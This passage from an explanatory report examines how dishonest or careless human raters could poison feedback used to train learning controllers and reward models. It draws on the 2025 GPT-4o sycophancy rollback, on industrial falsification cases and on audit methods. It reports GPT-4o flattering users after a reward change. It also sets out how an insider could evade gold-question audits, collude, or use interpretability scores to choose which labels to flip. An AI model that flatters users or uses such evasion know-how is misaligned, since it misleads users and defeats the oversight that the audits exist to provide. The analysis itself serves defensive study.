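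These clues work best on written answers. A preference label is a single click, so it contains no wording or punctuation to examine, and a dishonest rater can avoid suspicion by waiting before clicking. The reviewers might therefore catch someone who pastes in a chatbot's comments but miss someone who reads both answers and deliberately chooses the worse one.

Raters who use AI only to save time could still bias a model. Different raters' careless mistakes partly cancel out, but if a hundred contractors ask the same chatbot which answer is better, they may all pass on its preferences. The effect could resemble that of one biased rater with a hundred accounts.

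Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and admitted to sometimes choosing the worst output on purpose to damage the training. At other times, the contractor paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor wasn't sure that any of this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

This is one anonymous admission, and nobody has measured its effect on a model. But it is the closest known real example of what the poisoning experiments simulate, which is an insider entering false judgements to harm a system. It doesn't show the full threat to a learning controller, because there is no sign that the contractor aimed for a particular change, watched how the model responded or increased the bias gradually.

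The contractor's doubt is probably justified. If honest raters prefer answer A 70% of the time, one rater in 200 who reverses every judgement lowers that share only to 69.8%. In a group of twelve, the same rater would lower it to 66.7%.

Always choosing the worst option is a crude attack, even in a small crew. It makes good and bad actions look more alike without favouring any particular fault, and gold questions (test items with known answers) should expose it more easily than a bias confined to one kind of decision.

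### When someone else uses the account

A webcam interview and a background check cover only the person who opens a rater account. If that person later sells or lends the account, the new user takes over a clean record and a history of acceptable work without having to pass either check. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of how often this happens. Low pay and sudden cancellations might tempt some raters to do it, but that is a guess about motives and doesn't show that a large market exists.

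Ordinary workplaces provide better evidence that a login doesn't prove identity. In Keeney and colleagues' study, 33% of the saboteurs used another person's username and password, and 20% used an account they had created without permission. In 92% of the cases where a saboteur had compromised an account, the account showed no suspicious activity before the first attack. In 65% of the 26 cases with information about shared passwords, the organisation hadn't changed them when an employee left.

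Shared logins would be especially damaging in a feedback channel. If everyone on a shift uses the same login, the plant can't tell which operator gave a label, so it can't audit individual raters. A former employee who knew the password could also keep giving feedback under the shift's name.

Outsiders have recently found it easier to break into networks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, originally built for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC stressed that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses, only faster and at lower cost. Some attacks gave intruders a foothold inside networks for later use, according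 to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

The NCSC's warning concerns intrusions in general, not stolen rater accounts. An intruder who reached a feedback channel could enter a burst of false labels immediately, but biasing the feedback gradually would take more work. The intruder would have to keep access for months, learn which judgements look normal in that plant and avoid contradicting the account's real owner, who would still be rating on every shift. An AI agent might do part of this by copying the owner's past ratings, so the effort alone may not deter everyone.

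### Honest ratings that changed ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Ordinary users' ratings helped make the new version sycophantic, although nobody was trying to harm the model. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

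OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

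A small change in weights can have this effect even if users' ratings stay the same. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal but 1 point higher on users' ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 90% and the ratings 10%, flattery scores 0.08 points lower overall, so training discourages it. With weights of 80% and 20%, it scores 0.04 points higher, so training encourages it.

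OpenAI tested the update before release, and most of the results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such tests measure, among other things, the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was therefore checking the model partly with the same kind of signal that had helped to bias it, and a model tends to do well on a test that uses the signal it was trained on.

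Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were positive, and later called that decision wrong. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began returning users to the previous version.

That is far quicker than the months or years in the fraud cases, but the change was large and sudden, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the same change had been spread over twenty small updates, each version would have seemed much like the last. A plant would also have far fewer people to notice such a change.

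The episode has led to disagreement about whether such ratings belong in training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comment appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI maintains that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. For a plant, giving up operators' judgements would defeat the purpose of the feedback channel. It is more practical to avoid using those judgements as both the training signal and the main test of the result.

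Honest operators can share a preference, just as ChatGPT's users did. Suppose a whole crew likes a controller that rarely sets off alarms, and rates it well for keeping the liquid level far from its limits. Their ratings may teach the controller to waste steam. Comparing the operators with one another would not reveal the waste, since they all agree, but a steam meter would.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block releases over concerns about behaviour, even when the A/B results look good. Similarly, if an updated controller feels wrong to an experienced engineer, a plant could hold back the update until someone has looked into why.

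## Industrial incidents involving false commands and false records

In early 2000, engineers in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia, spent weeks looking for faults in a new sewage control system before they concluded that someone was causing the problems by sending false commands to the pumps. A former employee later sent false commands at a water plant in Kansas. At Walkerton in Ontario and Sellafield in England, staff instead entered false measurements, which is closer to giving false feedback. None of the four cases involved a learning controller, so they show how people discover falsification but not how such a controller would respond to it.

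### False commands at Maroochy Shire

The shire had 142 sewage pumping stations, each with a small computer that received commands by radio. A contractor called Hunter Watertech had installed them. Its site supervisor, Vitek Boden, resigned in December 1999 after a disagreement with the company, and the council turned him down for a job in January. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, reports that he then drove around the district with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the station computers, sending commands while posing as a pumping station. He no longer had legitimate access, but he had Hunter Watertech's equipment and software and knew the system better than the council's technicians did.

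Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms failed to reach the control centre, and stations lost contact with it. Abrams and Weiss date the first faults to 9 February, while Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts them in late January. Before then, the system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day. Boden's convictions cover 28 February to 23 April. Depending on the start date, the interference lasted between eight and twelve weeks. In late March, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped.

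The council first suspected the installation, which was reasonable for a new system. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the stations' settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced by itself. The engineers couldn't see why, because nothing logged the radio messages. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the engineers added a logging program in early February.

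A Hunter Watertech employee named Yager used the log to trace the corrupting messages to station 14, but when he went there he found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed the station's number from 14 to 3, so that any messages it sent would carry the new number. On 16 March the corrupting messages still carried number 14, so another machine had to be sending them. Yager blocked the intruder for a while, but his own computer briefly lost access to the network, and the intruder came back as station 1.

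A plant that suspected a stolen rater account could run a similar test by moving the real operator to a new account and checking whether feedback still arrived under the old one. This wouldn't catch an operator who gave false feedback under their own name.

The engineers knew that a person was responsible but not who it was, and the police arrested Boden five weeks later. Abrams and Weiss give two versions of the arrest, one in which a policeman happened to stop him for a traffic offence and one in which the police already had him under surveillance. The police found a station computer in his car set to number 4, the number the intruder had used that evening. The laptop's startup and shutdown times were consistent with the attacks in Yager's log. Serial numbers linked the radio and the station computer to Hunter Watertech.

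Boden argued that malfunctions or council staff could have caused some of the messages. On one day, identical messages came from three addresses, and the prosecution blamed him for only one of them. Engineers testified that maintenance staff had sent the others while trying to repair the damage, so the repair and sabotage messages in the log differed only in the sender's address.

The timing evidence worked because a false command acts at once. When a pump stops, the log shows which message arrived just before. A false label has no effect until the next round of training, where it is one of perhaps thousands of labels. An investigator could still show that an operator entered the label, but would have trouble linking it to anything the controller did a month later.

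The two studies also differ on when the problems ended. Abrams and Weiss report that they stopped when the police arrested Boden. Idaho National Laboratory says that faults did not return to normal levels until October, because the problems had compounded. Both could be right if the damage outlasted his access. A biased controller could recover just as slowly, since closing the insider's account does not undo earlier training.

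### A login that still worked in Ellsworth County

On the evening of 27 March 2019, a former employee of a rural water district in Ellsworth County, Kansas, used his phone to log in to the district's remote-desktop software. He shut down the treatment plant and turned off one of its filters. In a second *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), Idaho National Laboratory explains that staff shared the login and that the district had not changed it when he left. Another shared code let him into the control software.

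The known interference lasted one evening, and the district said it did not affect customers' drinking water. The report does not give the evidence that identified him, the time staff took to notice the shutdown, or the person or cause first suspected.

Idaho National Laboratory lists 56 signs that staff could in principle have noticed before the shutdown, and rates 48 of them as easy to notice, largely because a remote login leaves entries in access logs. But it also says staff were unlikely to find those entries suspicious, because several people were allowed to use the same account and the software was part of normal business.

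A former operator who used such an account to rate a controller wouldn't shut anything down, and a shutdown was probably the one sign that alerted staff in Kansas.

### Invented chlorine readings at Walkerton

False records can last much longer than false commands, because nothing stops working when someone writes down the wrong number. Operators in Walkerton, a town of about 5,000 people supplied by three wells, were supposed to add enough chlorine to the water to leave at least 0.5 milligrams per litre after 15 minutes. If this residual is lower than expected, contamination may be using up the chlorine. In 1978, the town's utility agreed to measure the residual daily at Well 5, which was vulnerable to contamination.

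The public inquiry into the 2000 E. coli outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario, found that the town's water operators measured chlorine only about once a week. The inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators* describes more than 20 years of invented chlorine readings, usually 0.5 or 0.75 mg/L. The operators didn't intend to hurt anyone. They thought the water was clean, drank it untreated themselves, and kept the chlorine low partly because residents complained about the taste. The false entries hid the low chlorine levels from the provincial environment ministry.

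Evidence against the entries existed almost from the start. In 1979, a ministry inspector measured 0.3 where the operators had recorded 0.5. Inspectors took nine more readings in 1991, 1995 and 1998, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.40 and averaged 0.27. If the residual had really reached 0.5 on 80% of days, the chance of finding it below 0.5 on all three of these later visits would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, even counting each visit as a single observation.

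The ministry gave about a week's notice of its visits. Before the 1991 inspection, the general manager, Stan Koebel, made sure the chlorine was set high enough, but the inspector still found only 0.3 and 0.35, and mistakenly believed that 0.3 was acceptable. The ministry later threatened to enforce its requirements but never took decisive steps.

A few readings were enough to show that the sheets were wrong, because the recorded values were roughly two to three times the true ones. Nine spot checks would provide almost no evidence that an operator's false labels had lowered a 70% preference to 66.5%.

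For the 1998 annual report, Koebel averaged the invented residuals and sent the ministry a figure of 0.60. The average hid the repetition in the daily entries. A month of identical values should have looked odd, because a real residual almost never stays the same from day to day. An outside laboratory tested the water for bacteria, but the operators chose which samples to send. One employee testified that 99.9% of the bottles he had labelled with a certain street address were filled from a tap at Well 7.

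The invented readings did the most harm in a rare situation, when heavy rain fell from 8 to 12 May 2000 and bacteria entered the supply through Well 5. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Events in Walkerton in May 2000*, the foreman, Frank Koebel, recorded a chlorine reading of 0.75 at that well on 13 and 14 May without testing the water, and the sheet for 15 May also showed 0.75. A real test would almost certainly have found no chlorine left. Water & Wastes Digest's *Walkerton Study* reports that seven people died and 2,300 fell ill. The inquiry concluded that daily testing probably wouldn't have prevented the outbreak but would very likely have made it much smaller.

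Health officials investigated picnics, barbecues and community events while Stan Koebel, the foreman's brother, assured them that the water was safe. The ministry sent John Earl on 22 May. He wondered about sabotage, because an anonymous caller had seemed to know a lot about the water system, and he asked whether any staff were discontented. The cause was years of neglect, whereas engineers at Maroochy had suspected the equipment when a man with a grievance was responsible.

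Well 7 had been pumping water without chlorine, so Frank Koebel then wrote a new sheet showing that it had not run from 3 to 9 May, and destroyed the original. But Well 7 had been the only well running that week. When Earl compared the sheets for all three wells, he noticed that none appeared to have been operating. The town had only about 20 hours of water in reserve, so the sheets could not all be true. He also doubted the Well 5 readings, which were all 0.75.

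At the inquiry, the operators admitted inventing the entries. The inspectors' nine readings were the only objective evidence of how much chlorine the operators had been adding.

### Copied measurements at Sellafield

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made pellets of uranium and plutonium oxide for foreign reactors at a pilot plant at Sellafield. POST's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, summarises the nuclear inspectorate's findings. A laser measured the diameter of every pellet, and the plant rejected any that were the wrong size. As an extra check requested by the customers, workers were then supposed to measure about 5% of the accepted pellets by hand and type the results into a spreadsheet, but some copied the numbers from earlier spreadsheets instead. Four of the plant's five shifts were involved to some extent.

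On 20 August 1999, a member of the quality control team noticed that the records for successive batches of pellets looked alike. A minister later told Parliament that this person was an agency contractor (Hansard, 2001). Two weeks after the discovery, one worker admitted falsifying data and another admitted knowing about it. BNFL informed the inspectorate on 10 September, the same day a newspaper told the company that it was about to publish the story.

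The copying went back at least three years. According to another minister's answer in Hansard (2000), someone accidentally deleted the measurements for a German lot in 1996, after the lot had passed, and the gap was filled with an earlier lot's data. This may have been a clumsy repair, but it put false data into the record.

BNFL at first underestimated the problem. According to The Independent, its count of falsified lots rose from 11 to 22, and it insisted that the checks on fuel already shipped to Japan were genuine. Greenpeace's *BNFL faces collapse as Japanese refuse to accept plutonium fuel* reports that a professor in Osaka had cast doubt on those data in September. In December, BNFL admitted irregularities in the delivered fuel too. One attentive person had found the first copies, but it took almost four months to establish that the shipped fuel was affected.

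Some copies were harder to spot than others. Green Action campaigned against the fuel, but its *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) quotes the inspectorate's admission that its statistical test missed one lot, in which someone had copied a large section of one spreadsheet to a different position in another.

Suppose two honestly recorded sheets of 600 readings have a one-in-five chance of matching on each row. About 120 rows will match by chance, while a copy will match on all 600. If someone pastes the copy one row lower, each reading is compared with an unrelated one, and the matches fall to about 120. A better test looks for long identical runs, wherever they occur in the two sheets. If the readings are independent, 20 in a row will match by chance about once in 95 trillion tries. There are at most 360,000 pairs of starting points, so a false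 alarm is still extremely unlikely.

Preference labels are harder to check this way because each has only two possible values. If raters choose A 70% of the time, two unrelated labels agree 58% of the time, and two honest lists of 600 labels would probably share at least one matching run of 20, so an auditor would need to look for much longer runs. The check would also miss an insider who judges every pair afresh with a slight bias, because none of those labels would be copied.

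The Japanese customer, Kansai Electric, instead compared the hand-measured samples with the laser's readings for whole lots, since a random sample should have roughly the same spread as the lot it comes from. According to Green Action, Kansai picked out 16 lots with especially large differences. It also reported that when a pellet measured outside the limits, workers turned it by 90 degrees to find an acceptable reading. Searching for duplicates would never expose this, because every reading is new and real. Of the practices in these four cases, this one is most like selective feedback. The inspectorate's office replied that the two kinds of measurement could disagree for several reasons, so a mismatch justifies a closer look but doesn't prove falsification.

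The inspectorate considered the fuel safe because the laser had checked every pellet. Green Action objects that the laser took all three readings near the middle of each pellet, not along its whole length. If so, the automatic record was good evidence about the middle but gave little information about the ends. A plant that checks operators' ratings against a meter likewise needs to establish what the meter covers.

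The inspectorate could not establish a motive. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it blamed management failure and said that tedious work, poor plant design and easily manipulated data had contributed. People who rate a controller's decisions all day may face similar conditions. Copying remains a problem in industry. BINDT's *HSE issues safety alert on radiograph duplication and falsification* (2024) describes a large boiler project in which an inspector noticed duplicate X-ray films of welds, and further investigation found large-scale falsification.

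### How the cases compare

| Case | Access used | Duration | First explanation | What exposed it | What proved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire | Contractor's radio equipment and software, kept after leaving | 8 to 12 weeks | Installation errors | Messages from a station number no longer in use | Radio log matched to the laptop, and serial numbers |
| Ellsworth County | Shared login, unchanged after he left | One evening | Not documented | Probably the shutdown itself | Not documented |
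| Walkerton | Operators' own daily sheets | More than 20 years | Food at social events, then possible sabotage | An outbreak, then sheets that contradicted one another | Inspectors' readings and the operators' admissions |
| Sellafield | Workers' own spreadsheets | At least 3 years | A problem limited to unshipped fuel | A colleague noticed similar records | Matching data and a worker's admission |

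The false records lasted for years and the false commands for weeks at most, but four cases are too few to estimate how long either usually lasts. These cases, like the fraud cases, are known only because somebody discovered them. Walkerton's false entries continued far longer than the 32-month average in the fraud study, and might have gone on if the rain had been lighter.

In both cases of false records, people falsified entries to save themselves trouble and left crude traces such as repeated values and copied blocks. Someone trying to bias a controller would have reason to vary the entries. Kansai Electric and the inspectors at Walkerton compared the records with independent measurements, and this check would still detect more careful falsification if the bias were large enough and concerned something an instrument can measure.

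A learning controller could also have made Walkerton's false entries more dangerous. Suppose software had set the chlorine dose, aiming for a residual of 0.5 and learning from the daily sheets. If the operators wrote 0.75 when the true residual was 0.27, the software would cut the dose by a third. Assuming the residual fell in proportion, it would drop to 0.18. If the operators kept writing 0.75, the next two updates would lower it to 0.12 and then 0.08. The Walkerton Inquiry found that Well 5 needed a continuous chlorine monitor, which would have shown the fall whatever the operators wrote.

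## Audits that test individual labellers

The inspectors at Walkerton could expose a false chlorine reading by measuring the chlorine themselves. Auditors cannot check most preference labels by measurement, so they have to compare a labeller's answer with another answer, such as one agreed in advance, one the labeller gave earlier or a colleague's. Each comparison misses some kinds of bias, and on a live controller an insider may be able to work out which kinds it misses.

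### Gold questions

An auditor can hide gold questions, which are questions with known answers, among a labeller's ordinary items. The auditor then counts the labeller's mistakes on these and assumes the labeller is about as careful with everything else. That assumption fails if the "known" answer is debatable or if the labeller can tell which items are gold.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derived the same two requirements from a model of a company and a paid annotator. To find suitable items, they selected the pairs of answers for which a reward model predicted people's preference most confidently. In most of the six human-preference datasets they tested, the reward model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time for the most confident tenth of pairs.

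They then ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, to compare gold questions chosen in this way with items that told the annotator what to do, such as "Please select the first option". They split annotators into those who got every gold question right and those who missed at least one, and compared the two groups' accuracy on ordinary items. The gap was wider with the realistic gold questions, so they better identified careful annotators. Nobody in the experiment was trying to bias the data, so the results apply only to carelessness.

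Gold questions are hard to keep secret. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can identify them collectively and then take more care over them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) adds that a small pool of gold questions leads to repeats, which workers notice and flag. Operators who share a control room could identify gold questions by talking to each other.

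Paying a bonus to annotators who pass can also weaken the test, according to an analysis by Liu, Cai and colleagues. If annotators' effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the company added gold questions. But annotators who know they are likely to pass can ease off until they are only just above the pass mark. The uncertainty then shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, so going from 100 questions to 400 cuts it by only a little more than half. An insider has the same reason to stay close to the pass mark.

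### How many gold questions an audit needs

Suppose an honest labeller gets 20% of the gold questions wrong, and the auditor wants to detect someone who gets 25% wrong. The second labeller could be just as competent as the first but reverse one judgement in twelve on purpose. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of flagging an honest labeller and wants an 80% chance of flagging the dishonest one. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, explains how to derive the number of questions from a bell-curve approximation:

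n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is an honest labeller's error rate and p₁ is a dishonest labeller's. The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₀ = 0.20 and p₁ = 0.25, the numerator is 0.658 + 0.365, or 1.023. Dividing by 0.05 gives about 20.5, and squaring that gives about 420 gold questions.

If one item in twenty is gold, the labeller has to judge about 8,400 items before the auditor can decide, nearly four times as many labels as the penicillin researchers collected in total. The auditor would then flag anyone with 98 or more errors on the 420 gold items. An honest labeller would average 84 errors and the dishonest one 105.

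Testing a whole crew takes even more gold questions per operator. If each of twelve honest operators has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, there is a 46% chance of flagging at least one. To lower that to about 5%, each operator would have to answer about 810 gold questions.

Crowdsourcing researchers often use far fewer gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* reports a rule of thumb that the number should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 8,400 labels that is about 92, which would give the auditor roughly a one-in-three chance of catching the labeller with the 25% error rate. But such rules have a different purpose. For instance, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler use control questions in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* to improve the combined answer from a crowd, and a rough idea of each worker's reliability may be enough for that.

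Clearer gold questions greatly reduce the number needed to detect an insider. If honest labellers get only 5% of them wrong, the same insider, still reversing one judgement in twelve, gets 12.5% wrong. Detecting that difference takes about 72 questions, or 1,440 labels. Cruder sabotage takes fewer questions to detect, and even with the harder questions, about 13 would expose someone who reversed half of their judgements.

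A group can make detection harder by dividing the reversals among its members. If all operators label equally often, six who each reverse one judgement in twelve do as much damage as one who reverses half, but the auditor needs 420 questions to catch each of them. The auditor could pool the six operators' results, but would have to identify the six first.

### Bias on items without a known answer

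Gold questions need clear answers, so an insider can pass the audit without identifying them by answering every clear item honestly and lying only on close ones. The insider then has the same 20% error rate on gold questions and the same 5% chance of being flagged as an honest labeller, whether the auditor uses 400 gold questions or 40,000.

These close comparisons are also the easiest to reverse. In the penicillin study, the pairs that fitted a written rule would make good gold questions, but the trade-offs left to the expert's judgement would not.

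Rare operating states pose a similar problem. The night operator in the earlier example lied only about restarts after a power cut. If all the gold questions come from normal operation, the operator's score looks perfect. The plant could write gold questions about restarts, but it would need engineers who agree on the right answers. It might also run out of recorded restarts after a few dozen questions.

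Letting an AI model set the missing answers is risky. A reward model trained on the crew's past labels may have absorbed the bias that the audit is looking for. General-purpose models can also miss problems that users notice, as Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer, and had AI models revise the answer with and without seeing the complaint. When only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it in 34% of cases if a large model had written the revisions, and in 54% if a small one had. These figures are rough, because another AI assessment determined which revisions had fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with people on real conversations. Still, an auditor who relied on such a judge might mark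 down an operator for noticing something that the model had missed.

### Expert checks and repeated items

A company can have an expert re-judge a sample of each labeller's items instead of preparing answers in advance. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how large the sample has to be. In their model, a labeller judges some share of the items carefully and flips a coin for the rest, and the company wants to know that share.

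On three of the four preference datasets studied, even an ideal test needed about 100 to 500 checked items per annotator, because most of the comparisons were close. If careful people choose answer A 60% of the time, a careful annotator agrees with a careful expert on 52% of such items (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and a coin-flipper agrees on 50%, so checking against the expert barely helps to identify who was careful. On items where 95% of careful people choose A, the careful annotator and the expert agree 90.5% of the time, and a careless annotator soon stands out. The fourth dataset had mostly clear items, so much smaller samples were enough.

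Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company able to pay experts for this much checking could have them do the labelling instead, but would then need someone to assess the experts.

One proposed audit shows each annotator some items twice and counts how often the two answers match, so disagreement between annotators doesn't affect the result. Suppose careful annotators repeat their own answer 95% of the time. An annotator who is careful on only 80% of items and flips a coin for the rest will repeat their answer 86% of the time. By the same formula as before, about 52 repeated items are enough to tell the two apart.

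Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that bad labels come from fatigue, lack of expertise or saving effort, and say they do not assume bad intentions. Repeating items is almost useless for detecting a deliberate, steady bias. An operator who always prefers the setting that wastes steam will give the same answer both times, and may score better than an honest colleague at the end of a long shift.

### Comparing labellers with one another

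A labelling company can easily have several people judge the same item, so an auditor can look for the person who disagrees with the others. In a plant, usually only the operator on shift sees a live decision, so the plant would have to record it and show the recording to other operators later, perhaps without the alarms and phone calls that influenced the original judgement.

Simple agreement rates treat every colleague as equally trustworthy. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates both the right answers and each labeller's reliability. It starts with a guess at the right answers, for example from a vote, and uses them to estimate how often each labeller is wrong. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to the reliable labellers, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

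Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better option. One labeller who is right 90% of the time chooses B, and two who are each right 60% of the time choose A. The odds in favour of A are (0.1/0.9) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.25, a probability of 20%, so the more reliable labeller outweighs the other two.

Testing individual labellers can work even when most of the labels are bad. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs an example in which most of the workers are spammers. Majority voting fails in this example no matter how much data is collected, but the Dawid–Skene method quickly converges on the right answers.

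*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the model to two public datasets of preference labels. One had 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, and the other had 11,824 comparisons with up to six labels each. Language models trained on the results usually did better on standard tests. With DPO, for example, one model's win rate on a set of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

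The method also changed which comparisons were used for training, because the researchers left out all ties. With ordinary averaging, about 12% of the comparisons in each dataset were ties. With the reliability model, 29% were ties in one dataset and 32% in the other. An auditor who adopts this method is therefore discarding between a quarter and a third of the comparisons based on estimates of the labellers' reliability.

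Some of those estimates were poor. Most of the 227 annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled very few items. A new or part-time operator could look unreliable for the same reason. The second dataset had no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the file as a stand-in. That may be good enough for improving a language model, but nobody could use it to investigate a person.

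For each labeller, the model produces a table of errors, which is more useful to an auditor than a single score. Suppose an operator is right 95% of the time when the wasteful setting is better but only 70% when the economical one is. The average, 82.5%, looks ordinary, but the table shows that the operator favours the wasteful setting. It can show this only if the plant records the options as "wasteful" and "economical". If the plant records them only as "left" and "right" and shuffles their positions, the errors will look evenly spread.

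Huang and colleagues also gave less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. A dishonest labeller can therefore weaken a preference without winning the vote. With five equally reliable annotators, their formula gives a unanimous comparison a weight of 0.88, which falls to 0.64 if one annotator votes the other way.

### When labellers collude or change

According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the Dawid–Skene model assumes that each labeller behaves the same way throughout and that labellers' mistakes are independent given the right answer. An insider who gradually increases a bias violates the first assumption. The model averages the honest months with the dishonest ones, so a long good record hides recent changes.

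Colluders violate the second assumption. Honest labellers whose choices are unrelated agree on only 58% of items in the earlier example, while two colluders who have settled on an answer agree on 100%. A model that treats agreement as a sign of reliability could rate the colluders above their honest colleagues, and then use the colluders' answers to mark their colleagues' answers as wrong.

*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested collusion by adding simulated workers to real datasets until they supplied half of all labels. For each task, the colluders all gave the same randomly chosen answer. A method that reweights the labels withstood them better than a simple majority vote did. But colluders who answer every task at random are easier to deal with than three operators who work honestly all year and agree to lie only about restarts.

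### Tracing a model's behaviour to particular labels

An auditor can also start from the trained model and look for labels that pushed it in a suspicious direction. Influence functions estimate each label's effect without retraining the model for every label. The auditor calculates how the reward model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more. A label that would increase the error is suspect.

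In symbols, the influence of label i is

influence(i) = −g_trusted′ H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the direction in which the model's error on label i rises fastest, g_trusted is the corresponding direction for the trusted set, and H describes how sharply the training error curves around the model's current settings. The influence is positive if reducing the error on label i would increase the error on the trusted set.

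Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on 15,000 labels from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour flattering ones. A randomly chosen flipped label scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. The other scoring methods they tried reached about 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

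Human reviewers also examined the 100 labels that the method ranked most suspicious in the original data, where no labels had been deliberately flipped. They judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100, so the method is a good way to decide which labels to check first. But they considered 38 of the suspicious labels correct and the other 15 ties, so a high influence score is weak grounds for disciplining a labeller.

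The results depended heavily on the trusted set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough, but they had to suit the bias being tested for. To find a preference for long answers, the researchers used a set in which the better answer was short. When the trusted comparisons came from a different dataset, the 80% result fell to 62%. A plant that suspects wasted steam would therefore need trusted comparisons about steam, and these might not reveal a bias about restarts.

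Min and colleagues scattered their flipped labels across the dataset and didn't try to identify a person. An auditor could add up the influence of each operator's labels. A bias too small to notice in any one label might show in the total. The calculation would also work on close comparisons that have no gold answer, as long as the trusted set covers similar decisions. Nobody seems to have tested this against a dishonest labeller.

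### Looking inside the reward model

A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits another model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable idea. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used one to examine reward models trained on about 102,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They looked for features much more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, or the reverse, and asked GPT-4o which of these concerned safety. Of 16,384 features, they kept 32. The most prominent one responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

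Shi and colleagues then used the 32 features to score every training pair, and removed the pairs whose labels seemed to favour the less safe answer. Removing the worst 4% raised the smaller model's score on a safety test from 92.3 to 94.2, but removing 10% raised it only to 93.4. They think heavier filtering also removes rare but informative cases. In a plant, those cases might well be the restarts.

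An attacker can also use the same scores effectively to choose which labels to flip. When Shi and colleagues flipped the 0.5% of labels that most strongly favoured safety, the safety score fell from 92.3 to 83.1, while the score for ordinary conversation barely changed. Flipping a random 0.5% did no damage. A plant should therefore restrict access to such an audit's results at least as tightly as access to the labels.

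*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds these features into the reward model and sorts them by whether they are associated with answers people like or dislike. An auditor could read the list and ask why the model rewards flattery, for example. For a controller with a few dozen measurements, a simple map like the penicillin researchers' may be enough. An engineer could plot reward against steam use, separately for normal running and restarts.

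Inspecting the model shows what it has learned to reward, but not whose feedback was responsible. If an engineer finds that the model rewards wasted steam, the cause might be one dishonest operator, a cautious crew or a badly designed display.

### Honest disagreement

Most of these audits penalise labellers whose answers differ from an answer key, from their colleagues' answers or from their own earlier answers. Honest labellers also differ in all three ways, and removing these labellers can change what the system learns.

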